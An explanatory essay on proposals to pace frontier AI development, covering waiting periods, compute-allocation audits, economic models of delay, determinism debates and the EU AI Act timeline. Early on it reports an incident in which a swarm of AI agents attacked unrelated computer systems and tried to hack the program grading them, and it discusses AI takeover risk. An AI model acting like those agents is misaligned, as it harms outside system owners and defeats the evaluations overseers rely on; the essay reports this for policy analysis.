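In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later put the number of signatures at over 1,300.

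The letter asked for the ability to slow down, without calling for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one reader, Daniel Eth, who compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to refusing to attach a giant rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

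He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little point in it because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compared doing alignment research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

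Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and they would then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He noted that some agreements between companies to slow down are legally difficult without government support, which is one reason his plan needs government involvement.

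In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Testing would be mandatory, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block internal training and use as well as release, which closes the gap in the June proposal. Above certain capability thresholds, a company could proceed only if its safety and security had improved to match. The three bills in Congress would give officials some of the same powers.

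The new element was a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that work on safety and security is exempt and that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

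The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure that investors and competitors put on AI companies. If that is right, the case for a law is stronger, because the company that recommends the limit will not accept it in full while its rivals are free to ignore it.

### From a speed limit to a prohibition

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants a much larger slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options that it has put forward:

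- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute going to customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable;
- a lag of, say, nine months on the models that a company may use for AI research;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

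In November, Larsen and Dean published a more concrete version for the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, auditors would check the figures, and capability research would get no more than 15% of compute.

Such measures differ greatly in how much time they would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

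| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
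| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The waits achieve little because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates for the waiting period come from one model, so their agreement is weak evidence. But if they are even roughly right, Amodei's speed limit would not gain the year or two that he considers valuable unless the agency made the waits much longer.

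Larsen and Dean think even a one-year delay would probably not prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to spend the year arranging something more durable. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as he could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would put off superintelligence until 2040.

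Others think slowing down is too weak a compromise. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement.

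Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He and Lifland agree on much of what a government should be able to do, but they differ on how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

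### An economic argument for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman worked out when the benefits of delaying a new technology outweigh the losses. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may prove dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back to the old one, so part of the harm is irreversible. Firms decide when to adopt the technology, and they do not bear all the damage they might cause.

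A two-period example shows the logic. Suppose the technology brings benefits worth 10 in each period and has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Everyone learns at the start of the second period whether it is dangerous. If it is, and people already depend on it, they lose 100 even if they stop using it.

If society adopts immediately, it gains 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of gaining another 10 and a 20% chance of losing 100. The expected total is 10 + 8 − 20 = −2. If society waits, it gains nothing in the first period and then adopts only if the technology is safe, for an expected total of 8. Waiting is better even though the technology is probably safe. But if people could drop a dangerous technology without loss, adopting immediately would be better, with an expected total of 10 + 8 = 18.

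Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, *B*, but avoids an irreversible loss, *D*, that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. It is worthwhile whenever *pD* is greater than *B*, as in the example, where *pD* is 20 and *B* is 10.

Sectors differ in how much harm they could suffer, so they should adopt the technology at different times. A sector that would lose only 20 has an expected loss of 4, less than the 10 it would gain by starting early, so it should start immediately. But if faster progress made the technology three times as powerful by the second period, and the possible loss tripled with it, the safer sector's expected loss would rise to 12. It should then wait too.

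Acemoglu and Lensman proved more general versions of these results. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically speeds up over time. When the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower if growth is faster. Unregulated firms make the wrong choice because some of the damage falls on other people. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally cannot fully correct this.

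The result depends on people learning while they wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster. If only use can reveal the danger in the example, a society that waits learns nothing, still expects a loss from adopting in the second period, and so never adopts. Its total is zero. If it first tries the technology in 5% of the economy, it gains 0.5, then an expected 8 from adopting everywhere if the trial goes well, minus an expected loss of 1 from the chance that the trial goes badly, for a total of 7.5. The argument therefore favours small trials over a ban where people learn by using the technology.

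Acemoglu and Lensman also studied when firms should adopt a technology, whereas the most ambitious proposals would stop companies from creating one. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument fits Amodei's waiting period best, because an AI company that uses a new model in its own research is adopting it, usually before anyone understands it well, and the rest of society shares the risk.

### What if safety research is unproductive?

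Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. A longer delay could let a rival overtake.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all the company's compute, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay.

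There is enough time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the work would take over 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

Under Gan's main policy, a company learns first and develops afterwards, putting all its compute into safety for a time while its stock of chips keeps growing. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. Even near the lowest productivity at which this policy works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all the value from the first two years.

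The scenario also shows how a slowdown without enough safety research could increase the danger. A model in use poses a risk every month, so slower progress means more months of exposure at each level of capability. Training a stronger model carries its own risk, which going slowly does not reduce. Some safety improvements don't require a slowdown. In the companion paper, moving compute from customers to safety research, with no delay to new capabilities, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

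All these figures, including the 75%, rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The model gives people who doubt that catastrophe is likely no reason to change their minds. It is more useful to people who already want a slowdown, because it shows that a promise of both low risk and a short delay depends on that unmeasured effect.

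### Defining self-improvement in law

A ban on recursive self-improvement needs a definition that a court can enforce. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a "broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI writes code for filtering data or makes calculations on chips more efficient, as it has done at AI companies for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding.

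A law against the whole spectrum of automation would outlaw ordinary programming tools. But if it covered only full automation, a company could have an engineer approve every step and argue that a human was involved.

The waiting period avoids this problem by specifying which model a company may use for research, and when. But officials would still have to define when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than the last one, and a company might try to avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement.

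Officials would also have to separate safety research, which Anthropic's version exempts, from capability research. Gan points out that this is hard, and that legitimate safety research can make models more capable. For example, a team that teaches a model to follow instructions reliably has probably made it safer and more useful.

The AI Futures Project would handle much of this through accounting. A company would log every job its chips run, including the hours and the model used, and auditors would sort the jobs into categories. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such records, even a waiting period, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors.

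On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. The method is better than a ban on "self-improvement", because auditors can check computing records even when they disagree about what "self-improvement" means. Somebody would still have to classify the difficult cases, as tax inspectors do when a business claims a tax credit for research.

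Leicht (2026) expects governments to try some form of pacing before long, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He warns that if nobody works out good mechanisms now, policymakers will choose a flawed one later. Even people who hope never to use such mechanisms therefore have a reason to do the preparatory work the employees asked for.

### What waiting costs

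Delaying AI by a year would also lead to many deaths if AI can speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Proponents reply that slowing frontier research need not keep existing AI from the public. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company that shifts compute away from capability research raises the share of its compute serving customers from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for better models but get more use out of the current ones. This is a good reply where current models are good enough. But a patient whose cure depends on a model that does not exist yet would still have to wait longer, and the case for delay then has to rest on the irreversible harm it might avoid.

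Leicht also mentions the risk that a country halts and later has to resume in a worse position. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, extra compute increasingly works like extra researchers. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not pool theirs.

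### What the proposers stand to gain

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. His company has an interest in the outcome, which invites the charge of regulatory capture, because a speed limit for everyone would tend to protect whoever is already ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence in the hope of raising everyone's standards, since this encourages its rivals to race as well.

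Several details count against the simplest version of the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The AI Futures Project, which sells no models, wants stricter limits than Anthropic.

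Self-interest may have more influence on how officials apply the rules. Under Amodei's plan, a company could cross a capability threshold once its safety had improved enough, and someone would have to judge when it had. Lifland prefers caps on compute. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous training, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is still so poor.

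## The case that policy can only delay what competition brings

A government that slows down its own AI companies risks letting foreign ones overtake them. People who hold the third view think this would happen sooner or later, and that laws on frontier models can delay the outcome but not change it.

People who think policy can only delay what competition brings make three main arguments: inventors everywhere converge on the same technologies, countries that hold back lose out to their rivals, and AI will give states less reason to serve their citizens. If sound, each argument would rule out a different kind of policy.

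### Inventors converge on the same technologies

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, make the boldest argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to replace human workers completely will come whatever anyone chooses, and that people can only hasten it or wait for others to build it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

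Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies can arrive only in a certain order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it at once.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other find much the same solutions, which suggests that few good solutions exist.
4. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can match, attempts to prevent it fail.
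5. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them.

Simultaneous invention is common. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

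These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had Héroult's process. That is discouraging for an AI researcher considering resigning in protest. But a government's laws bind every inventor in the country, and neither France nor the United States was trying to stop anyone from smelting aluminium.

Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies.

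Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, wrote a point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism*, named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. A lack of draught animals does not fully explain this, because people can push carts, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. In *No True Scotland*, Maas draws a similar lesson from other premodern cases, which suggest that technology could have taken more paths than we would naively assume.

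A determinist can answer that Mexico eventually got wheeled transport. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since anyone can explain a missing technology by saying that not enough time has passed. But carts came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest, so in this case rivalry produced the kind of change that Barnett and colleagues attribute to the logic of invention. One of Drago's own examples also suggests that competition drives such changes. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, which Drago attributes to a lack of the kind of competition that produces them.

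Barnett and colleagues also have to explain why governments did restrain some technologies. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take many decades to give any country an advantage. Attempts to restrict printing, industrial machinery and encryption, by contrast, failed. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the outcomes were known. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues seem to judge how decisive a technology was by whether people ended up building it. They do make a prediction about full automation in advance, but they give no date by which anyone could prove it wrong.

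They illustrate the advantage of full automation with housework. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago thinks tools that assist people could still compete for a long time, because they have more potential customers and so would improve faster. Drago also counted the clumsiness of AI agents at the time in favour of assistive tools.

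Recent work has weakened that part of the reply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

Drago's example of renewable energy has lasted better. Governments subsidised solar power when it could not compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheap as manufacturers made more panels. Barnett and colleagues mostly discuss attempts to block a technology. A state can also subsidise an alternative until it can compete unaided, although nobody knows whether assistive AI would ever be able to.

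Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, and Workshop Labs is developing the kind of personal AI that Drago recommends. Drago suggests that people who really thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that full automation will come eventually, so it makes sense for them to hire people to bring it about sooner. If more effort can do that, however, reducing the effort can delay automation, and they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

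If this argument is sound, nobody can prevent full automation forever. A permanent ban would therefore fail, but a waiting period, a licence or a liability rule could still work, because none of them depends on stopping the technology for good.

Even if competition limits what policy can do, countries might not all end up in the same place. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, thinks that the way a society produces things does much to shape it. But in *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller notes as an analogy that plenty of water never reaches the sea and sits in lakes and glaciers, sometimes miles above it.

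Keller's main example is the British Empire, which was too expensive to last. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent, but they did so in different ways. The Americans broke away early and still have unusually strong protection for free speech because of their priorities in the 1780s. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully. Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

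Political independence is not a technology, but the analogy shows how an outcome can be inevitable in outline and still leave people with a great deal to decide. Highly automated societies could likewise differ in ways that matter greatly to the people living in them.

### Rivals punish restraint

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account of determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), arguing that whether it holds depends partly on scale. Scholars who study one invention closely find people making choices at every stage, but over long periods and across many countries, military and economic competition narrows the range of results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues summarise his point in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025): everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but competition still constrains the larger outcome.

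Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". A society that declines a useful technology may lose a war or fall behind in trade, or it may copy its rivals to avoid those outcomes. Either way the technology spreads, even if nobody likes the result. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who wrote more bluntly that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

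Competitive pressure should be especially strong for AI. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that the most profound military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, more than from particular weapons. A country that gave up AI would therefore lose much more than one kind of weapon. But if the advantage comes from using a technology widely, a country could restrain a few frontier companies and still gain a lot by spreading existing models through its industry and armed forces.

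A simple game shows why restraint is difficult. Countries A and B each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. In the table, the first number is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

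An agreement can change this if it punishes cheating. Suppose a country that races secretly is caught with probability *d* and then incurs a penalty *p*. Cheating against a rival that holds back is now worth 4 − *dp* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so the penalty deters cheating only if *dp* is greater than 1.

The penalty for cheating has to be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than 10 if they catch only a tenth. A penalty of 10 is far larger than anything else at stake in the game, and a threat that large may not be believable. An agreement therefore depends heavily on verification, which is the hardest part of nuclear arms control.

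No world government exists to collect the penalty, but a country can punish a cheat by racing too. If the game repeats indefinitely, a country that cheats gains 1 in the first round and then loses 1 in every later round, because both countries now each get 2 instead of 3. Holding back is worthwhile as long as each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Recursive self-improvement could remove this protection. If AI's help with research let one country turn a small lead into a permanent one, that country would have no later rounds to worry about.

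This result depends on the numbers, and in particular on racing being safe for the country that does it. Suppose instead that a race by either country could end in a catastrophe that hurts both, lowering each one's payoff by 1.5 on average. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If its rival is racing, it still does better to race too, getting 0.5 instead of −0.5. Neither country now wants to cheat, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

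People often disagree about whether the United States and China could reach an agreement because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A leader who thinks the danger is small will expect the rival to cheat whenever possible, while one who thinks it is large will believe the rival has good reason not to, provided the rival's leaders also understand the danger.

The game also leaves out kinds of restraint that sacrifice little progress. In the first table, a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 2. But a safety rule might lower its payoff by only 0.1 through lost progress and raise it by 0.3 by preventing accidents at home. A country would want that rule whatever its rival did. A country that is well ahead can also hold back more before falling behind than one that is level with its rival, so Parrack's estimate of the American lead in computing power matters.

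Competition also does not eliminate every society that declines a technology. Keller cites the Amish, who have kept to their old ways despite every incentive to modernise, and adds that in feudal times less efficient societies would have been conquered. But the Amish are not a very reassuring example, because they live under the protection of a state with the most advanced armed forces in the world.

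Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, prefers an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. This does not answer Dafoe's argument, which is about what happens to people who decline a technology while their rivals adopt it.

If Dafoe is right, a country acting alone cannot keep up restraint that puts it at a competitive disadvantage for long. This is a serious problem for Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards, unless the pause is short enough to preserve the American lead. It is much less of a problem for a treaty, because the same reasoning shows what a treaty would need in order to work.

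### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The arguments so far have been about a government that wants to protect its people but may fail. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would keep wanting to. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI does more and more of the work. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

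Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove politicians, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws without being forced to. They think this dependence may matter even more than elections. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers, for instance, gave states a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

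AI could make governments less dependent on workers for tax revenue. Suppose a government raises 80 from workers and 20 from companies. A policy that makes workers 10% poorer costs it 8 in revenue, while a rule that cuts company profits by 10% costs it only 2. If AI takes over most of the work and the shares reverse, harming workers costs the government 2 and restraining AI companies costs it 8. Even the same officials would then have a strong financial reason to leave the industry alone.

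Soldiers and police officers are another check on governments because they can refuse orders. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if AI drafts and interprets most of the law, citizens may be unable to understand their own rights without help from another AI.

Their precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses the same comparison but overstates it by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Those two countries are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say. Oil does not always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy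 long before it found oil and remained one.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes an earlier article by Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. The obvious remedy is to tax the profits of AI and share them out. Mechanize expects redistribution to keep people comfortable even if wages collapse, since rich countries already redistribute on a huge scale even though the wealthy would rather they did not.

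Kulveit and colleagues explain why redistribution might not last. Citizens living on government payments would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Redistribution would solve the economic problem, but it would make people rely more on democratic institutions just as AI was weakening them. Today's welfare states developed while governments needed workers, so their record is a poor guide to what governments would do without that need.

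This argument also counts against the view that ordinary law is adequate, because courts, sectoral regulators and utility rules protect the public only as long as somebody with power wants them to. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them would fall behind the others. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

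Jedlička objects that people would fight back. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so in their account society slides towards disaster without any real opposition. Workers, voters and parties respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so Jedlička thinks the most serious upheaval could come before the most advanced AI does.

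Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and they think companies would use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against it. Still, Jedlička is right that none of this has to happen smoothly. Protest is most likely to work while governments still need people's labour and taxes, so his objection makes early resistance more plausible than late. It does not show that the resistance would win or lead to sensible laws.

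A different reply starts from what governments do. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relations among people. All three simplify the world to manage it, in ways that help some people at the expense of others.

One example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. This made a national market possible, but it also let the owners of grain elevators mix grain of different qualities and sell the mixture at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged against them.

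Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels when governments use AI. Officials have to balance aims that have no common measure, so a more powerful computer cannot work out the right answer. For example, no calculation can settle how much delay in paying benefits is acceptable to prevent fraud. Farrell and Shalizi therefore think replacing a bureaucracy wholesale with AI is implausible, and that mixing the two will produce more political conflict.

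In *ai as a social technology by henry farell*, a set of notes on a talk by Farrell, one listener complains that Farrell is too quick to dismiss the possibility of AI as capable as people arriving soon. That is a fair criticism of his view of the technology, but the point about officials would still hold, because a more capable machine would still have to choose between aims that people weigh differently.

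The bigger difficulty is that AI would make citizens less necessary if it earned most of the money and did most of the policing, even if it were a poor official. Citizens can also engage in conflict without gaining influence, as the Chicago farmers discovered. Farrell and Shalizi themselves expect many citizens to struggle to describe what AI is doing to them.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, offers evidence for both sides. It used language models for many open-ended tasks, often very badly, according to Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. This suggests that officials are harder to replace than enthusiasts think. But the project also shows that leaders may want to replace them, partly because officials can resist orders from the top, which is one of the incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe.

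Farrell contrasts DOGE with reformers who want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Some of the same technology might help either project, so a government has to choose whom its officials should answer to. A legislature can influence that choice now, for instance by deciding which decisions a person must make and who may challenge them.

If the argument about erosion is sound, governments have limited time to act. *Position* draws this conclusion and urges them to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. But an early law may not be enough, since a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it. Measures that leave people with some power of their own, such as part ownership of AI or control over how the state uses it, would probably last longer than a promise of payments.

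### Being built is not the same as being settled

There is good reason to expect that very capable AI will be built somewhere. Rivalry gives governments and companies a strong reason to build it, and falling costs will help it spread. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if the best systems stopped improving, much of what they can do now would become cheap.

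A country that banned frontier research would therefore still have to live with powerful AI. But it doesn't follow that no one can control when the technology arrives, how safe it is or who owns it.

Timing is the easiest to change. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to cause delay, and a delay counts as steering. AI's history also suggests that the timing was never fixed. Drago points out that Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept the work secret, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no financial return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but it is hard to believe the choices made no difference.

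Competition encourages developers to make AI reliable for its owners, because a company or an army has little use for AI that ignores instructions. It gives developers much less reason to protect anyone else, as the steamboat operators showed. Governments can make developers pay for the harm they do to others, but a rule expensive enough to put a country behind its rivals will need those rivals' cooperation.

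The arguments for inevitability are weakest when applied to ownership. Barnett and colleagues claim that social structures converge along with technologies, and note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had monarchs and nobles. But countries with modern technology have very different political systems. Keller mentions that insulting the king is still illegal in Thailand. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell argues that major technological changes take so long partly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

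Governments can take part in that fight through taxes, competition law, public investment and rules on ownership. Kulveit and colleagues give them a reason not to wait, because people who have lost their wages will find it harder to demand a share of what replaced them.

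## Whether lawmaking can keep pace with AI

A government that decides to act early still has to get its law into force in time. The European Union was the first to attempt a comprehensive AI law, so its AI Act is the longest record of how much time that takes.

### The AI Act, from proposal to full effect

EU bodies had been working on AI policy since 2018, as Marcelin and Killmayer note in *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that ranks job applicants, and required much less of the rest.

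This scheme had no obvious place for a model that can rank job applicants, write malware and tutor children. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and during 2023 the EU "scrambled", as CSIS puts it, to cover such models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties started later, and some have not started yet. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

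| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties, and most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
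| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

The postponements come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its preamble, the Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would apply the rules were late.

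According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

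If the current dates hold, the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Parliament and the Council took up about half of that time. The other half is the wait between the Act's entry into force and the date when companies must comply with these rules, so a faster vote would have shortened only part of the delay.

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models. Their developers had legal duties by August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, although the Commission could not fine them for another year. The Act called for a code of practice with practical guidance by 2 May 2025, but the code did not appear until 10 July, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That left companies just over three weeks to study it before the duties applied.

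Many high-risk systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt, because the Act covers older systems only after a significant change in design. A supplier could therefore rush out a hiring tool in November 2027 and leave its design unchanged. But the speed of the technology helps the law here, because few AI products stay the same for long, and a supplier that keeps improving its product will probably bring it under the rules.

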